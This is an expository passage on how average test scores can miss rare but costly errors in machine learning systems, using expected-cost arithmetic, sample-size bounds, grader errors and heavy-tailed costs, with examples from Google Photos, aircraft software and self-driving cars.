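# Why Standard Test Scores Miss Rare and Costly AI Errors

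## What a test score measures and how it can miss costly errors

Developers usually judge an AI system by its average score on a set of test cases. They collect examples with known correct answers, run the system on them and report one number, such as the percentage of photographs it labels correctly. If the test cases are drawn independently from the same distribution as the cases the system will meet in use (the same mix of easy, hard, ordinary and unusual cases), the test is an i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") evaluation. The average then estimates how the system will do on future cases, and it works well for common errors. But it can badly mislead about an error that is rare and very costly, because a sample of ordinary size may contain no instance of that error, and the scoring rule may count it as no worse than a trivial one.

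### From test cases to an average

Machine learning begins with a large set of candidate prediction rules, such as all the possible settings of a neural network. A training procedure then picks a rule that does well on the training data. The rule's score on those data overstates how good the rule is. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) explains why with an example from archery. Suppose a coach picks a competitor by letting every archer shoot once. If there are enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bull's eye by luck and be picked over a better one. Developers therefore keep some examples, called held-out test data, out of the selection and score the chosen rule on them, which is like having the winning archer shoot again.

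The loss is the quantity that training is meant to minimize, and the metric is the rule that turns results on test cases into a score. People often use similar formulas for both, but they are separate choices, and a good loss need not weight errors by how much they matter in use. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) examines the common practice of weighting errors unequally in the loss, such as counting a missed pneumonia for more than a false alarm. In the paper's two applications, this practice backfired, and training with a loss that weighted errors equally, then adjusting the predictions afterwards, would have worked better. A developer can therefore have good reasons to weight errors equally in training, but needs a separate reason to do so when judging the finished system.

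A test average estimates how a system will perform on future cases. The metric assigns the numbers L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ to n test cases. Each test case comes from the same distribution as a future case, so each L has the same expected value as the metric on a future case, and so does their average. Because the test cases are also independent, lucky and unlucky draws partly cancel, and the typical gap between the average and that expected value shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If a system's true error rate is 5% and the test has 10,000 cases, the measured rate will fall between roughly 4.6% and 5.4% about 95 times in 100, which is precise enough for most purposes.

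### The expected-cost formula

People who rely on a system care about what its errors do to them as well as how often it errs. Suppose errors come in kinds, numbered k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let pₖ be the probability that a case in use ends in an error of kind k, and let cₖ be the cost of that error: the harm or loss that it causes, whether or not the metric records it. Correct answers cost nothing. The average cost per case, or expected cost, is then

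expected cost = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + p₃c₃ + … = Σ pₖcₖ

The kinds of error can be as specific as the application requires. *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* (Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues, 2021) mentions a stop-sign detector, whose evaluation would normally ignore whether the picture also contains a pedestrian or a cyclist. In the formula, "missed stop sign, cyclist present" gets its own p and c.

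Each term is the product of an error's frequency and its cost, so an error that occurs once in a million cases and costs a million units adds as much to the sum as one that occurs every time and costs one unit. A test score can miss the rare error's contribution in two ways.

**A test sample may not contain the costly error.** Suppose a system makes a minor error, costing 1 unit, in 5% of cases and a costly error, costing 1,000,000 units, in one case per million. The expected cost is 0.05 × 1 + 0.000001 × 1,000,000 = 1.05 units per case, and the costly error accounts for about 95% of it. The probability that a sample of 10,000 i.i.d. cases contains no costly error is (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 99%. A tester with such a sample would estimate a cost of about 0.05 units per case, roughly a twentieth of the true value, even if she recorded the true cost of every error she saw. If the sample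 did contain one costly error, that error alone would add 1,000,000 / 10,000 = 100 units to her average, and her estimate would be about 95 times the true value.

Over many repetitions of the test these estimates would average out to the right answer, which is all that the theory promised. That is little comfort to somebody who runs the test once. The usual error bars give no warning either, because the tester computes them from the spread of costs in her sample, and a sample without the costly error has only the small spread of the cheap ones. Meanwhile a deployment of a billion cases would produce the costly error about a thousand times. (Sample-size bounds make precise how many cases she would have needed.)

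**The metric may weight all errors equally.** Setting every cₖ in the formula to 1 leaves Σ pₖ, the plain error rate. *Types of Cost in Inductive Concept Learning* describes the error rate as this special case of a cost matrix, a table that assigns a cost to each decision, with zero for a correct answer and one for any mistake. Weighting errors equally can reverse a ranking even when the costly error is common enough for any decent test to catch. Suppose minor errors cost 1 unit and costly ones cost 100. System A makes minor errors in 4% of cases and costly errors in 0.5%. System B makes minor errors in 6% and costly errors in 0.1%. A has the better accuracy, 95.5% against 93.9%. But A's expected cost is 0.04 + 0.50 = 0.54 units per case and B's is 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.16, so the more accurate system's errors cost more than three times as much. Even with ten million test cases, a tester would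 know both accuracies very precisely and still pick A.

Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues traced how evaluators arrive at equal weights, in *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (2022). They start from what a prospective user wants, an understanding of how a model will behave in its surroundings, and list six simplifications that turn this into an accuracy figure:

1. Only the consequences of using the model count.
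2. The surroundings shrink to the model's inputs, its predictions and the correct answers.
3. The inputs drop out, so that missing a pedestrian on the sidewalk looks the same as missing one who is crossing the road.
4. A number stands for the effect on each person, and an average stands for the effect on everybody.
5. All failures become equivalent.
6. The test data stand in for the cases met in use.

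The expected-cost formula is a better target than accuracy, though it isn't neutral. It undoes the third and fifth steps but still relies on the fourth. It requires a number for every harm, and Hutchinson and colleagues doubt that such numbers always make sense.

### Why this is not distribution shift

When a system with a fine test score does badly in use, people usually suspect distribution shift, a difference between the cases tested and the cases met in use. In the notation above, the pₖ differ between the test and use. *High Test-Set Accuracy Is Not Enough*, a letter to machine learning practitioners, gives a typical example. A speech recognizer scores well on average because few British speakers are in the test set, but then the product becomes popular in the United Kingdom and its accuracy plummets.

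The two worked examples don't have that problem, because the testers drew their cases from exactly the distribution in use, and each pₖ was the same in testing and in use. One tester missed the costly error because 10,000 draws rarely include a one-in-a-million event, and the other saw it but assigned it the wrong cost. Matching the test data perfectly to real use would not correct either mistake. The letter also separates the two problems, listing poor performance on important examples under its own heading. Users may forgive a search engine for mediocre results on "apple pie recipe", but someone who types "youtube" has one site in mind. According to the letter, weighting test examples by importance can address this in theory but does not always work in practice.

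Each problem needs a different remedy. A developer can address shift by collecting test cases that look more like real use. If the sample is too small, the developer needs more cases, or cases chosen so that failures are more likely to appear. Only a change in the scoring can fix equal weights. Hutchinson and colleagues point out that some robustness evaluations address shift directly but leave the other five simplifications in place, so a system can pass a demanding test for shift and still make a serious error whose harm the scoring doesn't account for.

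### The Google Photos case

In May 2015 Google released Google Photos, an app that labels the people, places and things in users' pictures. A couple of months later Jacky Alciné, a software developer, found that it had labeled photos of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". The New York Times explained in *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023) that the word is particularly offensive because it echoes centuries of racist tropes. Google said it was "appalled". Yonatan Zunger, the Google executive who answered Alciné, called the error "high on my list of bugs you 'never' want to see happen", according to the BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder* (2015).

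Zunger also said that the app had labeled people of all races as dogs, according to ANSA's *Google apologises for tagging black people as 'gorillas'* (2015). A metric that counts mistakes gives the same weight to labeling a person as a dog and labeling a Black person as a gorilla, but Zunger clearly did not think these errors were equally bad. At least one person at Google therefore had a rough idea of how harmful each error was, though this does not show whether the training objective or the tests reflected it.

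In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell concedes that it is unclear exactly how Google's algorithm came to mistake a person for a gorilla, but he calls it "almost certain" that the algorithm minimized a loss function that assigned the same cost to every error. Under such a function, that mistake was no more serious than taking a Norfolk terrier for a Norwich terrier. A company might treat all errors equally without meaning to, he explains, because thousands of possible labels make millions of pairs that a system can confuse, and it is hard to write down a cost for each.

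This is Russell's conjecture. Google published no full account of the cause, and two former employees gave The New York Times a different explanation. They said the training data had too few photographs of Black people and Google had not asked enough employees to test the feature before launch. In *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, AlgorithmWatch lists several possible causes of such errors and concludes that nobody can identify the precise ones without an independent audit.

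The explanations are compatible. A shortage of photographs would make this error more likely, weighting all errors equally would mean that training did not specifically reduce it, and limited testing would leave it for a user to find. If the test images had the same shortage as the training images, distribution shift also played a part. The case is therefore much better evidence that two similar-looking mistakes can differ greatly in the harm they cause than that equal weights alone cause disasters.

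Google responded by stopping the app from labeling anything as a gorilla. When The New York Times tested it with 44 images in 2023, the app still found no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys. A Google spokesman said the benefit of such labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm." The block lowers the app's accuracy on monkeys and apes to zero, but by Google's reckoning it also lowers the expected harm. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher who later worked with the Photos team, also defended removing the label, at least for a while, because people seldom need it and a mistake does great harm. She added that with billions of users, even a glitch that affects one person in a billion will surface.

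### The argument against testing only the average

Rostamzadeh and colleagues argue that testing against a reference distribution actively discourages developers from looking for corner cases, which are unusual inputs on which a failure may do severe harm. Greer's *Rethinking Testing of Machine Learned Models* (2022) has nearly the same abstract.

When every test case counts equally, the score depends most on common cases and least on rare ones. A developer who spends a month fixing a failure that affects one case in 100,000 can raise accuracy by at most 0.001 percentage points, while one who reduces a common, harmless error gets a visible gain. A system with 99% accuracy can therefore have a severe vulnerability in the remaining 1%, and developers whose target is the score have little reason to look for it. Rostamzadeh and colleagues extend this criticism to research on distribution shift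 and fairness, most of which, they say, still estimates how likely an error is under some reference distribution.

They follow the example of software engineering, where testers write down conditions under which a program might fail and check each one. They recommend designing test cases for the task's corner cases, rating the severity of each failure so that the worst get attention first, and testing the model together with the components it will work with. For a self-driving car, misclassifying a pedestrian should count as a more severe failure than misclassifying a can on the street.

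The argument about weighting is arithmetic and hard to dispute. The argument about discouragement is a claim about how researchers behave, and the paper includes no measurement of it. The nearest thing to evidence is the survey by Hutchinson and colleagues, which shares several authors with the paper. They sampled 200 papers from leading conferences on language processing and computer vision. Of the 195 that evaluated a model, 175 used test data from the same distribution as the training data, and only 26 reported error bars of any kind. They also noticed that evaluations typically included no analysis of errors. These findings fit the complaint, but they show only that a habit is widespread, not that it keeps researchers from doing something better.

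Corner-case testing with a list of hand-written cases can show that a failure is possible, but it doesn't estimate the failure's probability pₖ, so nobody can tell whether it will happen weekly or never. It also covers only the failures that somebody thought of.

That is one reason to keep i.i.d. testing. It also catches overfitting, where a rule has learned chance patterns in its training data and does worse on new cases, and it lets researchers compare two learning methods on equal terms, which was the aim of most of the surveyed papers. Hutchinson and colleagues grant that it would give good guarantees about an application if developers could establish what distribution the application will face. That is right for the frequencies of common errors. An error that occurs in one case in 100 will appear about 100 times in a test of 10,000, give or take 20, and multiplying its measured rate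 by a realistic cost gives a sound estimate of its term in the sum. An error that occurs in one case in a million will appear, on average, once in every 100 tests of that size.

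## How many tests it takes to find or rule out a rare error

A test of 10,000 cases will probably miss an error that occurs once in a million cases. A clean result is still evidence against frequent failure, because a system that failed often would almost certainly have failed at least once during the test. The tester can use simple probability to calculate the lowest failure rate she can rule out, and how many more cases she would need to rule out a lower one.

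### What a clean test rules out

Suppose each case ends in the error with probability p, the failure rate, and the cases are independent. The probability that all n cases in a test pass is then (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the luckier the tester must be to see no failures. By convention, statisticians reject a value of p at 95% confidence if it would make a clean test less than 5% likely. The highest rate that survives is the solution of

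(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. It is a good approximation for more than about 30 tests. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

A developer who runs 1,000 tests and sees no failures can therefore rule out failure rates above 0.3%, but not lower ones. If the product then handles 10 million cases, a 0.3% rate would mean 30,000 failures. The true number may well be zero, but 1,000 tests without a failure are consistent with both.

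The same rule shows how little the tester in the earlier example knew about her expected cost. Her 10,000 cases contained no instance of an error that costs 1,000,000 units, so she could rule out only rates above 0.03%. At that rate, the error would add 300 units per case to an expected cost she had measured as 0.05. To lower that bound to one unit per case, she would need three million cases without the error. In general, a tester who can tolerate b units per case from an error that costs c units needs about 3c/b cases without it, so for the same b, an error that does ten times the harm requires ten times the testing.

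After release, the probability of at least one failure in N uses is

1 − (1 − p)^N

At a rate of one in a million, this is about 63% for a million uses and 99.995% for 10 million.

### Measuring a rate takes more tests than ruling one out

If a system fails each of n independent cases with probability p, the number of failures has a mean of np and a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)), or about √(np) when p is small. The relative standard error of the measured failure rate is therefore about 1/√(np), so precision depends almost entirely on how many failures the tester sees. With 100 failures the typical error is 10% of the rate, and with four it is 50%.

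| Failure rate | Clean tests needed to rule out a higher rate (95% confidence) | Tests needed to measure the rate with a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 100 million |

These numbers apply when the tester draws cases as often as they occur in use. Importance sampling, which draws likely failures more often and reweights the results, can reduce the number of tests needed.

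The middle column also assumes that the test finds no failures, but often it will find some. A system with a failure rate of exactly one in a million has only a 5% chance of completing three million cases without a failure. To have a 95% chance, it would need a failure rate nearly 60 times lower. A test with one failure can still usefully limit how high the failure rate might be. The exact binomial calculation raises the upper bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, provided that the tester chose n beforehand and didn't keep testing until the results looked better.

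### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes these limits for programs that control aircraft or nuclear reactors. Such programs were typically required to have a failure probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ on a mission of one to ten hours. At 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission, one copy of the program would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1,141,550 years, before its first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years, but a single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

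Butler and Finelli also examined a shortcut, in which programmers fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one program they analyzed, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would reach the aircraft standard after 23 fixes. But finding the last of those bugs alone would take about 340,000 years, because the bugs that remain after each fix are rarer.

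Butler and Finelli found one exception. A program that receives only one input a day, but processes it in a tenth of a second, can get through years of inputs in hours. Testing it to the same standard has an expected duration of 1.32 years. An AI model that sorts images or documents can likewise process stored cases much faster than new ones arrive. But somebody still has to decide whether each answer is right, and they note that this often takes longer than running the program.

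The 95% in the rule of three describes how seldom a worse system would pass the test. It is not the probability that this particular system is good. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, went after that probability directly with Bayesian inference, which starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it on the evidence. They modeled an observer with no useful prior knowledge, who has watched a program run for t₀ hours without failure. For that observer, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

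t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of failing in the next 1,000. To have an even chance of surviving a billion hours, it must first run for a billion hours without failing. Other ways of representing ignorance give somewhat different numbers, but Littlewood and Strigini argue that none can close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

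The usual limit for catastrophic failures in civil aircraft was one in a billion hours, though the official version excluded software faults. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that meets this limit has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. The guidance for aircraft software set no numerical target for software errors, because no available method could verify one with enough confidence. British nuclear guidelines told engineers never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding safety level, yet acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

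Kalra and Paddock applied the same mathematics to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organization RAND. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. If each mile counts as a test, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars are no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving by the same fleet. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, the developer would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing it. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars'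 injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and others used the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This hardly affects the figures above, since the first comes from the binomial formula and the two larger ones assume roughly 100 deaths, enough for the normal approximation to work. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, calls the 400-year figure "just silly". He calculates that a larger fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven one hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years.

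Jones is right that a larger fleet would finish the test sooner, but putting 100,000 cars on public roads is a deployment. Kalra and Paddock were asking whether developers could demonstrate safety before releasing the cars to consumers. If the cars were as dangerous as human drivers, the larger fleet would kill the same number of people during the test, about 96.

### When test cases are not independent

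All these figures count independent tests, and a test set can contain far fewer of those than its size suggests. Suppose a developer writes 100 prompt templates and fills each with 100 different names, which gives her 10,000 prompts. If a flaw affects whole templates, so that all 100 variants pass or fail together, she has effectively run 100 tests. A clean result then rules out error rates above 3% instead of 0.03%.

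Usually the dependence is only partial. If the cases come in groups of m, and failures within a group have correlation ρ, a standard correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With groups of 100 and a correlation of 0.1, 10,000 cases give about as much information as 920 independent ones. A tester who found no failures cannot estimate ρ from her results, so she has to judge it from how she built the test set.

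Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a harmful request nine times and comply the tenth. The probability that one fixed input produces a given behavior is called its elicitation probability. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, estimated such probabilities by repeatedly giving four models, including GPT-4o, the same 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark. With three answers per prompt, which is close to normal practice, the models' average safety scores ranged from about 0.77 to 0.99. He then collected 100 answers per prompt at the same setting, and the share of prompts without a single failure fell for every model.

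That drop comes partly from sampling more answers. If a prompt has an elicitation probability of 1%, three answers will include at least one failure about 3% of the time, and 100 answers will about 63% of the time, even though the model hasn't changed. A more informative finding is that models with similar scores in the short test could have quite different failure rates in the long one.

Repeating the same prompts does not make up for having too few of them. If all 9,000 answers from a model had been safe, Broadwater could have put the average elicitation probability of those 90 prompts below about 0.03%, but he would have learned much less about other prompts. If a flaw appeared every time on 3% of such prompts and never on the rest, a random sample of 90 would miss it about 6% of the time, however often he repeated each prompt. Broadwater also cautions that answers from the same service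 may be correlated, which would make the binomial error bars too narrow. His prompts are all safety tests, so the rates apply to requests of that kind and not to all of a product's traffic.

He found that the estimates settled after about 20 to 50 answers per prompt, and suggests that testers could stop once they do. This works when failures are fairly common. When failures are rare, the estimate will often stay at zero for all 50 answers, so it will look settled and the tester will stop before a failure has had much chance to appear.

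### When each training run is a test

Sometimes the training process itself needs repeated testing. Companies often fine-tune a language model, meaning they train an existing model further for a particular task, and repeat the procedure for each customer or update. The results vary with the random seed, which determines things like the order of the training examples. A million test cases on one finished model show how that model behaves, but they count as only one observation when estimating how often the procedure produces a bad model.

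In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) tested 36 combinations of model and training set, which they call recipes. They ran each recipe 59 times, for 2,124 runs in total. The task was to detect made-up answers to questions, and a run failed if its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was below 0.70. In one recipe, most runs scored about 0.97, but 12 of the 59 failed, several with scores near chance. The mean was 0.884, though almost none of the runs had that score. Of the 27 recipes whose mean was at least 0.70, 15 failed in more than one run in ten.

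Choi and colleagues propose that developers publish the number of runs, the number of failures and an exact binomial upper bound on the failure rate. At 90% confidence, five runs without a failure only rule out failure rates above 37%, and it takes 22 such runs to rule out rates above 10%. Ruling out rates above 1% at 99% confidence takes 459. Developers must set the number of runs in advance, use a fresh seed for each and count every run, including those they would rather discard.

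They tested this rule by approving recipes on half of the runs and checking them on the other half. Only 0.6% of the approved recipes exceeded the 10% limit on the held-out runs, compared with nearly half of those approved on their mean. But the rule is so strict that a recipe that fails in one run in 20, well within the limit, would be approved after 59 runs only about four times in ten. None of the 300 published model descriptions that Choi and colleagues surveyed included a failure rate for training.

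### Errors in labels and graders

A tester who collects a million outputs cannot read them all, so she will probably have a program grade them. Suppose 10 of the outputs are true failures, and the grader catches all 10 but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the good outputs. She gets about 1,000 false flags along with the 10 real ones. If she counts every flag as a failure, she will report a failure rate of about 0.1%, a hundred times the true rate. Enlarging the test to ten million outputs would not fix this, because she would get about 100 true failures and 10,000 false flags, the same proportion as before.

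She could try to subtract the false flags. Let s be the share of true failures that the grader catches and f the share of good outputs that it flags. The flagged share is q = sp + f(1 − p), and so

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

The formula is correct but nearly useless here, because q and f are almost equal. She is looking for 10 failures, but chance alone changes the number of false flags by about √1,000, or 32, from one test of a million outputs to the next. She also needs a very exact value of f. To estimate it with a standard error no larger than the true failure rate, she would have to run the grader on about ten million outputs that she already knew to be good, and if she could tell which outputs were good, she wouldn't need the grader. In practice, she can't distinguish failures much rarer than f from chance variation in the false flags.

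People usually handle this by rechecking the outputs the grader flags. Reading 1,010 outputs is feasible, and careful readers would narrow them down to roughly the 10 real errors.

Rechecking flagged outputs doesn't find the failures that the grader missed. If the grader catches only half of all failures, the upper bound after a clean test doubles, from 3/n to 6/n. If it never recognizes a certain kind of failure, more tests won't help, because it will pass every instance. The tester can check a random sample of the unflagged outputs for misses, but then the rule of three applies to the number she reads. If she reads a thousand and finds no failures, the million could still contain 3,000 that the grader missed.

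Wrong reference answers also limit how small an error rate a test can detect. If 1% of the answer key is wrong, a flawless system scores 99%, and nobody could detect a true error rate of 0.01% from the score without checking the key. A system that makes the same mistake as the key is marked correct.

Even with a reliable grader, the measured failure rate depends on what counts as a failure. Broadwater used a judge that sorted each answer into a category. When he counted only harmful answers, Gemma 3N, a small model from Google, failed 5.4% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B failed 1.3% of the time, a ratio of about four. When he also counted answers that should have been refusals but weren't, the rates were 19.5% and 1.7%, and the ratio rose to eleven. Counting gibberish as well left Gemma's rate unchanged but raised GPT-OSS's to 7.8%, which cut the ratio to 2.5. If the 9,000 answers per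 model were independent, the standard errors would be below half a percentage point, so the definition of failure mattered far more than sampling error.

### What evidence from before the test can add

Much of the discussion so far has assumed that nothing is known about the system except its test results. In a message that Jones quotes, Strigini criticizes Kalra and Paddock for making this assumption. He argues that no company would build a self-driving car without taking many precautions, and that these give some confidence in the car before its first mile. He thinks it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to that confidence.

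A full Bayesian analysis requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and hardly anyone has a well-founded opinion on whether a rate is nearer three or four in ten million. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only one limited statement from an expert, such as being 90% sure that the rate is at most one in ten million. The analyst then fills in everything else as pessimistically as that statement allows. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) studied how to turn such expert claims into conservative ones, on the grounds that judgment will always play some part.

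Suppose first that there are no test results. An expert believes that the failure rate is at most y, with doubt x. In the worst case consistent with this, the rate is exactly y if she is right, and the system always fails if she is wrong. The probability that the next case fails is then

(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy

If she is 99% sure that the rate is at most one in a million, the result is about 1%. Nearly all of that comes from her 1% doubt, which is ten thousand times larger than the rate she is claiming.

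Testing quickly disposes of the possibility that the system always fails, so the pessimist has to put the doubt where a clean test is less likely to expose it. Say the developer wants to show that the rate is at most b, and the expert has confidence θ that it is at most some smaller value ε. The worst case now is a rate of exactly ε if the expert is right and a rate just above b if she is wrong. After n clean tests, Bayes' rule gives the developer a confidence of at least

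θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

If b is one in a million, ε is one in ten million, and the developer wants 95% confidence, then an expert who starts out 50% sure needs to see about 3.3 million clean tests. That is no fewer than the rule of three requires, so the prior evidence has not reduced the testing. If the expert starts out 90% sure, about 830,000 tests are enough. If she starts out 95% sure, no tests are necessary, because she already has the confidence the developer wants. Prior evidence can therefore reduce the testing severalfold, but only if it is nearly sufficient by itself. Littlewood and Strigini came to a similar conclusion. They found that after a 1,000-hour test, an observer could believe in a median time to failure of a million hours only by more or less believing in it from the start.

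The expert also needs evidence for her 90%. A developer might point to a method that has worked before. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has succeeded in all n previous projects, an observer with no other information should put its chance of succeeding next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2), so eight straight successes would justify 90%. But success here means a failure rate of at most one in ten million, and establishing that for a single earlier project takes about 30 million uses without a failure. The new project must also resemble the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity for software.

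Such an argument can go wrong. Choi and colleagues' recipe for BERT-base, a small language model, had no failures in 59 runs, but 20 of 29 runs failed when they applied the same training settings to a closely related task, detecting made-up statements in dialogue. The record of an earlier version of a system has the same weakness. According to Littlewood and Strigini, some large programs eventually stop getting more reliable because each new fix is as likely to do harm as good. A developer who relies on that record has to show that the changes since then could not have introduced the error in question.

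Redundancy is another common argument. If three programs vote, and each independently fails once in a million inputs, a majority will be wrong only about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson gave a million inputs to 27 separately written versions of a program and found far more simultaneous failures than they would expect if the versions failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini offer one explanation, which is that some inputs are harder and tend to make every version fail. Anyone who uses the redundancy argument therefore needs evidence about how often the versions fail together, which is also a rare event. Butler and Finelli give a case in which testers could run the system for 100 years, see no joint failure and still underestimate its failure rate by a factor of several hundred.

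Unlike testing, a proof can rule out an error altogether. Google's block on the label "gorilla" is a very simple example. If the program removes that label from every result, nobody needs to test three million photographs to know that it won't appear. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a proof may contain a mistake, and that even a correct one applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may leave out something that matters. Removing "gorilla" doesn't prevent other offensive labels that the engineers didn't think to block.

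## Why average cost is underestimated when a few errors carry most of it

A tester who counts failures can at least put an upper bound on a rate she hasn't managed to measure. If she adds up costs instead, the errors missing from her sample may account for most of the total. Suppose a system makes a common error, costing 1 unit, in 1% of cases and a rare error, costing one million units, in one case per million. Its expected cost per case is

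0.01 × 1 + 0.000001 × 1,000,000 = 1.01

and the rare error accounts for 99% of that. About 99% of test sets of 10,000 cases contain no rare error, and from any of those the tester would estimate a cost of about 0.01.

### Why an unbiased estimate is usually too low

The sample mean is unbiased, so it averages out to the true value over many repetitions of the test. Here, the true value is about 1, and about 99 estimates fall near 0.01 for every one near 100. No single test set of 10,000 cases can give an estimate close to 1, because the estimate is near 0.01 without a rare error and each rare error adds 100.

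| Test cases | Chance of no rare error | Estimate with no rare error | Estimate with exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99% | 0.01 | 100.01 |
| 100,000 | 90% | 0.01 | 10.01 |
| 1 million | 37% | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 10 million | 0.005% | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Below about 690,000 cases, most test sets contain no rare error, so most estimates are too low by a factor of about 100.

The error bars are wrong by much more than that. The true standard deviation of the cost per case is about 1,000, so the average over 10,000 cases has a standard error of about 10. A tester who has seen only common errors would calculate a standard deviation of 0.1 and a standard error of 0.001, which is ten thousand times too small.

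She would also choose badly between systems. Suppose a second system makes the common error twice as often but never makes the rare one. Its expected cost is 0.02, about a fiftieth of the first system's 1.01. In roughly 99 tests out of 100, she would measure 0.01 for the first system and 0.02 for the second, so she would reject the second.

The tester can't solve this problem with a better formula. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, prove a limit on all estimators by comparing two distributions that differ only in a rare value. When that value is absent from the sample, the data from both look the same, so any formula gives the same estimate for both. Here, the second distribution could belong to a system that makes only the common error and has a true average cost of 0.01 per case. If her sample contains no rare error, the tester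 can't tell which of the two systems she has.

Lugosi and Mendelson also describe estimators that handle occasional extreme values better than the sample mean does. For the median of means, the tester splits her sample into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of those averages. For 95% confidence, their theorem requires 24 blocks and guarantees an error of at most about 98 units with 10,000 cases. This bound is valid but too loose to be useful when the true value is 1.01. If her test happens to contain one rare error, that error affects only one block and the median stays near 0.01. She avoids reporting 100.01, but she reports about 0.01 even though her test contained the error she needed to know about.

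### When costs are heavy-tailed

In this example the sample mean does settle eventually. With 100 million cases its standard error is 0.1. Real costs are often less orderly, because one kind of error can do anything from trivial to enormous damage. A distribution is heavy-tailed if very large values are much more common than under a bell curve. A standard model is the power law, in which the probability that the cost C exceeds x is

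P(C > x) = x^(−a), for x of at least 1

The smaller the exponent a, the heavier the tail. If a is above 2, the variance is finite and the typical error of the sample mean shrinks as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many cases. If a is between 1 and 2, the mean is still finite, at a/(a − 1), but the variance is infinite. Lugosi and Mendelson's results imply that the smallest error any estimator can guarantee shrinks roughly as n^(−(a − 1)/a) in this range. Halving that error takes eight times as many cases at a = 1.5 and about 2,000 times as many at a = 1.1. If a is 1 or less, the mean is infinite and the sample average grows without limit as more cases are tested.

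When a few errors account for most of the cost, most samples underestimate the average. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) notes that for some power laws, such as the 80/20 rule, 92% of observations fall below the true mean.

Real costs have a limit, so the expected cost is always finite. But the limit helps with estimating it only if the sample includes costs near that limit. In the running example, no cost can exceed one million, and 10,000 cases are still far too few to estimate the average well.

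A mild version of this problem occurs when a language model's answer runs far too long or repeats itself endlessly. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes such answers as rare under ordinary prompts, invisible in average-case evaluation and disproportionately costly when they occur. Their cost is easy to measure because it grows with the number of tokens (word fragments) the model generates.

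A cautious tester might add a safety margin to her estimate. *Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization* (2025) examines the equivalent for a cautiously low estimate of a mean, where a margin is subtracted from the sample average. Under heavy tails, if the risk of overestimating the mean is to fall fast enough as the sample grows, the margin has to grow without limit, which makes the estimate worthless. In the running example, the right margin would be 1.00 on a measured cost of 0.01, and the tester could not work that out from her data.

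She could instead truncate the costs, capping each one at some maximum before averaging. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) shows that truncation stabilizes estimates of tail costs while controlling bias, given an assumption about how heavy the tail is. A sample that lacks the tail can't justify that assumption, so she would need other evidence for it. If she capped costs at 1,000, the rare error would add 0.001 to the expected cost instead of 1, and she would have a stable estimate of the average capped cost instead of the actual average cost.

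### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

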